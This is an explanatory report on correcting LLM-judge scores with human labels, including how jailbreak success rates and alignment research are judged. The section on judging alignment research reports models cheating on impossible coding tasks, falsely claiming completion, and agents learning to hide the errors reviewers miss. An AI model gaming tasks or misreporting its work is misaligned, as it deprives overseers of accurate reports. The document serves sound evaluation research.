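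Between a single average and a verdict on every answer lies the task of scoring a fixed set of models. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use many LLM comparisons to find the main ways in which judges rank the models, and then use human comparisons to find the combination that best matches people's preferences. With N models, d such patterns and n human comparisons, the expected errors are approximately

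human comparisons alone: (N − 1) / 2n

human comparisons guided by judges: d / 2n + Δ

Δ is the approximation error that remains if no combination of the judges' patterns matches human preferences. With 20 models, two patterns and a Δ of 0.01, the judges help if there are fewer than 850 human comparisons. Beyond that, Δ outweighs the benefit of using the judges, and the developer would do better to ignore them. Cai and colleagues therefore let the data determine how much weight the judges get. Labels can overcome a shared error here because people can compare every model many times, whereas most answers in a large test never get a human label.

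A developer who wants to correct individual verdicts should use most labels on the answers where judges disagree, since errors are about four times as common there in Kohli's data. But some labels should go to a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because otherwise the developer can't estimate how many errors the judges share.

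## When the human labels are disputed or wrong

Every correction described so far moves the judge's average towards the annotators' average, so it also reproduces the annotators' mistakes. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the annotators miss a quarter of these but raise no false alarms. Out of 10,000 outputs, they label 1,500 as harmful instead of 2,000. With unlimited labels, PPI, PPI++, Rogan-Gladen and a plain average of the labels all converge to 15%. With 10,000 labels, the 95% interval for the plain average runs from 14.3% to 15.7%.

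Comparisons between models can go wrong too. If 24% of a second model's outputs are harmful, but the harm is so subtle that annotators miss half of these outputs, its labelled rate is 12%. The more dangerous model then looks safer, and extra labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Careless mistakes and shared blind spots

The annotators in this example might be careless, with each of them overlooking a random quarter of the harmful outputs. Or they might share a blind spot, because a quarter of the harmful outputs contain something that none of them recognises, such as dangerous chemistry written in trade jargon. One label per output gives 15% in both cases, but several labels per output give different results:

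| Annotators per output, majority vote | Labelled rate if they are careless | Labelled rate if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 15.0% |
| 9 | 19.0% | 15.0% |

Since these annotators never raise false alarms, the developer could also count an output as harmful if any annotator flags it. Three careless annotators would then find 19.7%, while three with a shared blind spot would still find 15%.

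Two annotators per output are enough to estimate how many harmful outputs careless annotators miss. For example, each might flag 15% of the outputs, with the second flagging three quarters of those the first flagged. If their mistakes are independent, each catches three quarters of all the harmful outputs, so the true rate is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. But if the annotators share a blind spot, the second flags everything the first flagged, and the same calculation gives a miss rate of zero. High agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right, and extra annotators can't fix a shared blind spot.

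Even without repeated labels, careless mistakes can cancel out in an average if there are as many misses as false alarms. But a developer has no reason to expect equal numbers, especially when harmful outputs are rare.

### Correcting for the annotators' errors

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* extends its correction for judges to cover imperfect human labels. If the developer knows how often the annotators err, the simplest approach is to apply the Rogan-Gladen formula a second time, with the annotators in the judge's place:

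θ = (labelled rate + annotators' specificity − 1) / (annotators' sensitivity + annotators' specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.15 + 1 − 1) / (0.75 + 1 − 1) = 0.20, the true rate. The result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. A developer who believes that the annotators miss only 10% of harmful outputs would get 0.167.

The developer may also want to know the judge's own error rates, and calculating these from imperfect labels requires a further assumption: that the judge and the annotators err independently given the truth. In other words, the judge must be just as likely to catch a harmful output that people missed as one that they caught. These two judges have the same true error rates, but only one meets the condition:

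| | Independent judge | Judge with the annotators' blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 1,500 harmful outputs that people caught | 1,050 | 1,350 |
| Flags among the 500 harmful outputs that people missed | 350 | 50 |
| Flags among the 8,000 harmless outputs | 400 | 400 |
| True sensitivity and specificity | 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.70 and 0.95 |
| Agreement with the human labels | 88% | 94% |
| Sensitivity and specificity after the correction | 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.90 and 1.00 |

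The correction estimates the judge's sensitivity from the 1,500 harmful outputs that people caught, which gives 0.90 for the judge with the blind spot. It then assumes that the judge also flagged 90% of the 500 harmful outputs that people missed, or 450. The judge flagged exactly 450 of the outputs that people called harmless, so the corrected number of false alarms is zero, but 400 of those 450 were false alarms.

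This doesn't affect the estimate for the model that the annotators labelled. The judge's raw score is 18%, and the annotators' known miss rate is enough to correct it to the true 20% (0.18 / 0.90). The estimate goes wrong when the developer reuses the judge's error rates for the next model. If 5% of that model's outputs are harmful, the judge's raw score is 8.25% and the corrected estimate is 9.2%, almost twice the true rate.

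The judge with the blind spot also agrees with the labels more often than the independent judge does, although both are right on 90% of outputs. A developer who picks judges by their agreement with people will therefore tend to pick ones that share people's mistakes.

### When more than one rating is defensible

So far, this report has covered outputs with one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where an annotator could reasonably give more than one answer. Most developers ask for a *forced choice*, in which the annotator must select a single option. The paper compares this with a *response set*, in which the annotator selects every option that seems reasonable.

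Forced choices can make a good judge look bad. Imagine a rude joke that some people would call toxic, and two judges that each rate it many times:

| | Annotators | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Both are reasonable | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Forced choice of "toxic" | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Judge A interprets the joke exactly as people do, but when both answers seem reasonable, it selects "toxic" four fifths of the time, while people select it a fifth of the time. Judge B never treats both answers as reasonable, but its forced choices match people's perfectly, so a developer using the usual validation would select it. More forced-choice labels would make the developer surer of this decision. Yet if a website wants to hide any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic,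 it should hide this joke, which only judge A would do.

Guerdan and colleagues divide the variation in human ratings into real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention and the effect of having to choose one option. They prove that a researcher can work back from forced choices to response sets if all annotators lapse at the same rate and choose in the same way among options that seem reasonable. But the researcher must know both the lapse rate and how often annotators choose each option in such cases, and forced-choice labels don't show either. For example, a result of 30% "toxic" fits both the annotators and judge B.

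One study tested five commercial LLMs as judges of toxicity in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when validation allowed for several reasonable ratings. This is a large loss, but it comes from one dataset and only five judges.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that their findings also cast doubt on PPI, which treats a single human rating as the truth. PPI correctly estimates how often people would choose "toxic" if forced to choose, but the developer may have wanted to know something else. Developers can fix this by changing what they ask annotators, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Without that option, a method like Lail's, which separates disagreement from ignorance, would count the split over the joke as disagreement,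 although half of the annotators accept both answers.

### Agreement as false evidence

Developers often check a doubtful label by asking another person or judge to review it. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) study what happens when reviewers share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If the longer of two answers is labelled as better, a reviewer who agrees might be recognising a correct label or sharing the labeller's preference for length.

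Suppose 70% of such labels are correct, and reviewers approve a correct label 90% of the time. They approve half of the wrong labels just as often, because of the shared bias, and the other half only 30% of the time. This is how likely the label is to be correct after a run of approvals:

| Approvals in a row | If the developer ignores the shared bias | If the developer allows for it |
|---|---|---|
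| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 82.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82.4% |

A developer who ignores the bias becomes certain of a label that has an 18% chance of being wrong. The approvals rule out wrong labels that reviewers would normally reject, but they can't separate correct labels from wrong ones that the bias leads reviewers to approve. This is more extreme than a panel counting for fewer votes than it has members, because further reviews eventually provide no information.

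JABER is a method for deciding what to do with a label after each review. It first updates the probability of each combination of label status (correct or wrong) and bias status (active or inactive). It then chooses whether to accept the label, request another review, obtain a new label, send the item to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved, by comparing the costs of these actions several steps ahead.

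Whether another review would help depends on how often a wrong label and an active bias occur together, not just on the probability of each. Suppose each has a 20% chance of occurring. If the bias is active exactly when the label is wrong, another review is useless and the item should go to an arbitrator. If the two never occur together, another review will probably reveal a wrong label.

When shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, tracking the combinations reduced the expected loss, which includes costs and mistakes, by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. Planning several steps ahead reduced it by an average of 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, JABER made no labelling errors, and its costs were 2.67% lower than with separate tracking and 16.99% lower than with one-step planning.

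These gains are modest, and they depend on knowing how the bias affects reviewers. Yang, Liwang and colleagues prove that their plan is optimal when the developer already knows the probabilities that describe this effect. In practice, someone has to estimate them from cases where the right answer is certain, so JABER can save money on reviews and arbitration only if it has a trusted source of answers.

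### Judging alignment research

Trusted answers are hardest to find in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. AI companies hope that AI agents will do more of this research, and people or LLM judges will have to assess the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automating the research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent deliberately sabotages it.

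Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute start from the fact that nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system. The paper calls this judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that people judge it in systematically flawed ways. It points out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light waves, with little evidence for it. Later experiments corrected that mistake, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone notices the error.

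People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Agents may make errors that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is in an experiment. They may produce more research than people can check, or arguments that people can't follow. They may also learn to make mainly the mistakes reviewers miss, because training on human approval removes the others.

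Corrections based on human labels can fail when training mainly removes the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an agent's work contains 110 errors, of which reviewers catch 100. Training then removes 90 of those 100 but none of the 10 that reviewers miss. Reviewers now find 10 errors although 20 remain, so their miss rate has risen from 9% to 50%. A developer who corrects for the old miss rate would estimate that only 11 errors remain.

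Errors can also arise when researchers combine results. If five studies would each wrongly clear a dangerous model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together once in 100,000 cases. But if they share an assumption that has even a 1% chance of being false, and every study would fail if it were, the risk is at least a thousand times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because AI agents share training data and weights.

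The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its most important step is thin. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they are concerned about future agents and harder tasks.

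### How well researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers provided the labels because there was no answer key. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers.

Getting usable labels was difficult. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This table shows how often their preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair:

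| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, agreement was no better than chance, and discussion didn't improve it. For strongly held preferences, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, and only the second figure was clearly better than chance. The rise may be luck, since it rests on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from strongly held preferences where one researcher's scores differed by at least two points. This is a sensible way to get more consistent labels, but it leaves out the close decisions, where good judgement would be most useful.

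The 77% is the rate at which two sets of opinions match, not the researchers' accuracy in choosing the better proposal. If both sets are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, each must be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then score about 87% on the benchmark, and Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief, such as too much faith in a fashionable technique, they could agree 77% of the time and be right much less often, and collecting more labels like these would not reveal the problem.

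The comparison also gives the researchers an advantage over the models. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their opinions and the models had not. One of the creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion.

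Adding some of the labels to the grading instructions as examples raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models often used the extra labels to work out which techniques particular annotators liked, instead of learning how to recognise good research.

Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance, and every other model Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range that guessing could produce. With 92 pairs, a score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The low scores could reflect poor research judgement or labels too idiosyncratic for anyone outside the group to predict.

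### Checking the labels themselves

A developer who doubts the labels can ask better-qualified experts to check some of them. In the example with 20% harmful outputs, 500 of the 8,500 outputs that the annotators called harmless were harmful. If experts check a random 400 of the 8,500, they will find about 24 harmful ones, which implies that the annotators missed harmful outputs amounting to about 5% of the total. Adding this to the annotators' 15% gives an estimate of about 20%, with a margin of about 2 points. This is PPI again, with the annotators as the judge and the experts supplying the labels.

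The sample has to be random, because sending experts only the items on which annotators disagree, as many teams do, would miss mistakes the annotators share. Experts also can't settle every dispute. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and found that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. A careful expert could resolve these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and would need an experiment to resolve. A further 21% came from giving different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty, and may have no right answer.

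Another approach is to choose tasks where measured results, rather than human opinions, determine success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, present this as an answer to Bowkis and colleagues. Their AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and public benchmarks measured whether the methods worked. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also carried over to larger models and to a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely exploited flaws in the original tests.

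*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) applied the same idea to research judgement. Models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development, while a separate agent wrote the code. The score depended on how much computing a model needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Models therefore look much better when they are judged by experimental results than by researchers' preferences. This doesn't show that the labels in TASTE are wrong, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to study. Even with a benchmark, someone still has to make the difficult judgement of whether a lower deception score means that a future system will be honest, which is the kind of question that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

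Developers can also insert known mistakes into sound work, mix it with ordinary work and count how many of those mistakes the reviewers find. If the reviewers miss 25 of 100, their miss rate is about 25%, give or take 8 points, and the developer can use this figure to correct the labelled rate. The same test shows whether the judge tends to miss the same mistakes as the reviewers. Of the 25 that the reviewers missed, the independent judge in the earlier table would catch about 17 or 18, and the other judge would catch 2 or 3.

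People can only plant mistakes they know how to make, so this test can't measure how often annotators miss errors that nobody has thought of. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than natural ones. If annotators catch 90% of the planted mistakes but only 75% of the natural ones, the corrected estimate in the example rises from 15% to 16.7% and stays there, however many mistakes the developer plants.

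## Whether more labels help in measuring harmful behaviour

Safety tests usually measure how often a model gives harmful answers, and developers use a judge for most of the counting. In a *jailbreak* test, the prompts are designed to make the model ignore its safeguards, and the *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Labels can correct this rate like any other average, but the correction is harder in safety tests because a judge's error rates can change drastically from one attack or evaluated model to the next. Outside jailbreak tests, harmful answers may also be so rare that a random sample of labelled answers contains almost none.

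### How judges err on jailbreak tests

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers to HarmBench requests. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's creators had trained for the purpose. The others were small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt. Gao reports *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, and *recall*, which is another name for sensitivity. People called about 270 of the answers harmful, and this number gives the share that each judge flagged:

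| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| People | | | 45% |

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the classifier, whose 53% becomes 44%. But it changes Qwen2.5-3B's 3.0% to 2.7%, because precision says nothing about the harm that a judge misses, as Gao acknowledges. The full correction also needs the recall:

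true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Precision is easy to measure, since the developer only has to label flagged answers. Recall is harder because it requires finding harmful answers that the judge didn't flag.

Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If 0.5% of answers were harmful, it would flag about 16.4% of all answers and its precision would be 3%. A developer who multiplied 16.4% by the old precision of 83.5% would report a harmful rate of 13.7% instead of 0.5%.

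Gao didn't tune the grading prompts, and larger judges should miss fewer harmful answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, combined three scores from GPT-5.4-mini and checked the result against 600 human labels. This more recent judge still missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. It missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model that fails mainly in biology would look safer than it is.

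The judge may miss much more than 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, because Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged attempts to label. All the successful jailbreaks in the final labels came from 400 attempts on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and people found 58 of them among the 206 unflagged attempts. If the judge flags only a fifth of all attempts, unflagged attempts are four times as common as flagged ones, and the miss rate estimated from the same labels rises to about 54%. A developer who uses the judge's verdicts to choose which attempts to label has to weight each group by its share of the whole test.

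### The error rates change with the test

Researchers usually validate a safety judge once and then use it on new attacks and models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this practice with five attacks on four models. One judge first flagged answers as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of them and found that only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful.

The researchers also tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to unmodified harmful requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Changing the score threshold for labelling an answer harmful didn't help much. On Llama's answers, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges' scores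 didn't solve the problem. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one usually was too.

The judges' near-chance accuracy on these answers may not apply to a whole safety test. One judge had already flagged every answer in the set, so it mostly lacked the plain refusals that judges grade easily. The study can't show how much harm judges miss, because people labelled only flagged answers. It does show that a flag can be weak evidence of harm, and that average accuracy on a whole test can hide this.

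Labels can still correct the average here. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful, a developer can multiply the number of flags by 0.22, provided that the labels come from the same attack and model. The researchers also suggest keeping only the 41 requests, out of 100, on which judges are most accurate. This raised average accuracy to 70%, but the test then leaves out the harms that judges identify least accurately.

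The evaluated model can matter even more than the attack. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, tested five models on conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. They compared two judges with people and reported the agreement, a version of it corrected for chance, and the false positive rate for each model. Together, these statistics imply the following counts, out of 149 answers per model:

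| Evaluated model | Harmful according to people | Harmful according to Llama Guard | Harmful according to the GPT judge | Share of harmful answers the GPT judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 134 | 118 | 5 | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 140 | 119 | 14 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 | 99 | 29 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 | 87 | 99 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 138 | 107 | 129 | 92% |

The GPT judge rated DeepSeek the safest model, but people found 90% of its answers harmful. Correcting DeepSeek's score with the error rates measured on Gemini would make the estimate worse, giving an impossible harmful rate of −13%. Labelling a random sample of 30 DeepSeek answers would have exposed the problem, because people would typically mark about 27 as harmful and the judge would flag one.

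Llama Guard's false positive rate ranged from 0.60 on DeepSeek (9 of 15 harmless answers) to zero on GPT-4.1 mini (0 of 11). Both rates are uncertain because they are based on so few answers. When nearly every answer in a labelled sample is harmful, the sample gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. The same problem affects the estimated rate of missed harm when few answers are harmful.

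The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers. A researcher's labels put the attack success rate at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to tell apart. The HarmBench classifier reported 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool reported 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation tool's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was mostly due to the tool's errors. Labelled answers from both models would have revealed this.

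Error rates measured for a judge no longer hold once outputs are selected because they satisfy that judge. For this reason, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends validating the whole selection procedure.

### When harmful answers are rare

A low rate of harm can still matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that harmful outputs which rarely appear in a test would still occur once a model answers enough people. Suppose 0.5% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. In 100,000 answers, a developer would find:

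| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The raw score is 2.44%, nearly five times the true rate. Only 18% of the flagged answers are harmful, and about one in 1,950 unflagged answers is harmful.

Most of the raw score comes from false alarms, so a small change in specificity can look like a large change in harm. If the harmful rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the raw score would rise from 2.44% to 2.88%. A fall in specificity from 98.0% to 97.6% would raise the score by about as much, even if the harmful rate stayed the same.

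Error in the judge's estimated false positive rate makes it hard for developers to check whether a model's rate of harmful behaviour is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true rate into a limit on the judge's raw score, using the same linear relationship as the Rogan-Gladen correction. For a judge with a false positive rate of 0.02 and a J of 0.88, a true limit of 1% becomes a raw limit of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 2.88%. But if the developer estimates the false positive rate from 3,000 harmless answers, the estimate has a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.44-point difference between the raw scores of a model at 0.5% and a model at 1%.

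#### Why random labels say little about misses

If people label 1,000 answers at random, about five will be harmful, and there is a 61% chance that the sample will include no harmful answers the judge missed. The developer would need about 20,000 labels to expect ten misses, and even ten would give only a rough estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

The judge doesn't make up for this shortage. Labels alone would put the harmful rate at 0.5%, plus or minus 0.44 percentage points. PPI++ with unlimited judge verdicts would reduce the number of labels needed by at most 16%, because so many of the judge's flags are false alarms. Plain PPI would double the margin of error.

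Sampling answers by the judge's verdict makes much better use of the labels than sampling at random. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes how random sampling wastes labels when one class is very rare, and recommends using more of the labels on the most informative items. Suppose the developer labels 500 flagged answers and 500 unflagged ones. About 92 of the flagged answers will be harmful, which is enough to estimate that harmful answers caught by the judge make up 0.45% of all answers, plus or minus 0.08 percentage points.

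The unflagged answers now account for most of the uncertainty. There is a 77% chance that the 500 labels contain no misses, in which case the estimate is 0.45% and looks more precise than it is. A single miss would add 0.2 points, because it represents about 195 unflagged answers.

Disagreement between evaluators can show where to look for misses. In Wan and colleagues' test, the eight evaluators disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, including 39 of the 48 that the researcher labelled harmful. A developer could therefore find most of the harmful answers by labelling about a tenth of the total. The developer would still need to label a random sample of the rest, because the evaluators might all miss the same harmful answers.

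Labels are also useful for answers that score near the judge's threshold. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) used one annotator to label 250 answers from four versions of an attack, with extra labels on scores near the threshold, and then weighted the results to represent all the answers. Human labels would have changed the four success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points, which wasn't enough to reverse the study's main comparisons. This is a sensible test because it checks whether the judge's errors differ between versions, but with about 60 labels per version, it could only detect fairly large differences.

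#### What it means to find no misses

Suppose people check 3,000 random unflagged answers and find no harmful ones. If more than one in 1,000 unflagged answers were harmful, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that at most one in 1,000 unflagged answers is harmful.

This is useful, but as many as 97 of the 97,560 unflagged answers could still be harmful. Since the judge caught 450 harmful answers, its sensitivity could be as low as 82%. In the example, the judge misses 50 harmful answers, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 21% of the time. If a model gives ten million answers, a miss rate just under 0.1% would mean that the judge failed to flag nearly 10,000 harmful ones. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 labels without a miss.

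Studies that find no misses often have far fewer labels than this. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) had people check equal numbers of attacks on AI agents that the judges had called successes and failures. They overturned some of the success verdicts but none of the failure verdicts. The paper rightly warns that this doesn't imply zero error among all the attacks.

Timm and colleagues had the same difficulty with the models that resisted attacks best. They labelled 100 random attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 on GPT-5.5. Reviewers first labelled five of the GPT-5.5 attempts as successful jailbreaks, none of which the judge had flagged, but a second, blind review overturned all five. That left no successful jailbreaks in either sample, so they could not estimate what share the judge misses on these models. The true success rate of attacks on each model could still be as high as about 3%.

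The second review covered only the cases where the judge and the first reviewer disagreed, so it couldn't find answers that both had graded wrongly.

### When the rubric or the judge's view is at fault

Some judge errors come from the instructions. A developer can measure these errors with labels, but it is often cheaper to fix the instructions.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) asked several judges to sort answers into four groups (refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish). On 900 answers from Gemma 3 12B, the judge Llama 3.1 8B never chose "compliance", so Gemma appeared perfectly safe. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128 compliant answers, of which Llama labelled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal. The two judges still agreed on 78.0% of the answers, because most were clear refusals.

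Three other small judges also classified most compliant answers as evasion, while several larger ones didn't. The rubric probably contributed, because it describes evasion partly by its style, such as fiction or disclaimers, and many of the harmful answers were in that style.

More labels would not make Llama use the missing "compliance" category, so a correction based only on that verdict would have no data to use. But Llama's other verdicts still help to predict compliance. If the reference judge is correct, 53% of the answers that Llama called evasive were compliant, compared with 4% of those it called refusals. A developer could estimate these shares from labels and use them to correct the average, which would reduce the number of labels needed by up to 31%. Using gpt-oss-120b as the judge with the same rubric would reduce it by up to 66%, so changing the judge is the better choice.

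A developer can detect this failure without labels by counting how often the judge uses each category. A count of zero compliant answers and 180 evasive ones is a good reason to read some of the evasive ones. The reference judge may also be too lenient. In a small sample from the same corpus, people marked 28.2% of answers as compliant, while the reference judge marked 14.9% of the same answers as compliant.

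Changing a definition can affect the results as much as changing the judge. After the first round of labelling, Bin Safi settled several disputed points, such as how to classify an answer that explains how to prevent a crime instead of how to commit it. Settling these points and reconciling the judge's separate sessions raised the share of answers that didn't count as refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, but barely changed the compliance rate.

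Nguyen and colleagues report that the definition of success had an even larger effect. One attack's success rate was 96.0% under a keyword check that counted any answer without a refusal phrase, but 2.7% under an LLM judge that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. Most of one model's answers merely restated the request.

Clearer wording can fix some of these errors. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested StrongReject's grading prompt, which tells the judge to treat irrelevant answers as refusals. The judge gave answers that only repeated the request an average score of 0.015 out of 1. JailbreakBench's prompt tells the judge to treat empty promises of help as harmless, but the judge still gave them an average of 0.961. A developer therefore has to test a new instruction on labelled examples of the error it is meant to fix.

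Other errors arise because the judge isn't given enough information. OpenAI's moderation tool receives the answer without the request, and in Wan and colleagues' test it wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool also has no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of the 35 harmful answers it missed across both models.

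Fixing only one of these faults would leave the score badly wrong, because the false alarms offset the misses. The tool flagged 40 of Llama 3's 520 answers (7.7%), but only six of those were harmful and 32 were refusals. Removing the refusals would lower the reported rate to 1.5%, compared with a labelled rate of 5.0%.

#### Three judges and the same missed escalation

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) studied AI agents that can send emails and edit files. Its harm scale runs from L0 (no harm) to L6 (a chain of escalating harmful actions), with sending data to an outsider at L4. A program assigned the reference grades from the full record of each agent's actions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then graded 188 of the same episodes from a simplified log.

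The three judges agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91), but all of them graded every episode in the worst category, L6, as L4. There were only three such episodes, so they hardly affected the agreement, and correcting them would raise the average grade by only 0.03 levels. A developer who looked only at these summary figures would conclude that the judges were excellent.

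The instructions may have caused the error. The judges had to score the "single worst outcome", which suggests grading one action instead of a sequence. The L6 definition is also unclear. In the tests, an L6 chain meant sending data to an outsider and then deleting the evidence, but deletion by itself is L3 on the scale, below sending. A judge that follows the instructions literally could reasonably grade the chain L4.

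Finding this problem by labelling random episodes would take many labels, because L6 episodes were so rare. It would be quicker to write a few obvious examples of each level and check whether the judge recognises them. If it doesn't, the developer can clarify the instructions, give the judge the full record, or use a program to detect the sequence.

### When to buy labels and when to change the judge

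A developer should read some of the judge's mistakes before paying for a large set of labels. Reading fifty flagged answers and fifty unflagged ones with high scores is often enough to reveal a common cause, such as the judge flagging refusals because they mention a weapon. If most of the mistakes share a cause, the developer should fix the rubric or give the judge more information.

A better rubric can improve a judge as much as a large number of extra labels. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran several published grading procedures with the same judge model and compared the results with human labels on 400 answers. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.2% for JailbreakBench's single question, 89.8% for StrongReject's rubric and 92.5% for JADES, which splits each harmful request into parts. The team that created JADES also made this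 dataset, which may have favoured their method, but JADES also came first on a second dataset from another team.

The benefit is greatest when harm is rare. In the example with a harmful rate of 0.5%, suppose a clearer rubric removed 90% of the false alarms, raising the specificity from 0.98 to 0.998. The share of flagged answers that are truly harmful would rise from 18% to 69%, and the maximum share of labels that PPI++ could save would rise from 16% to 62%.

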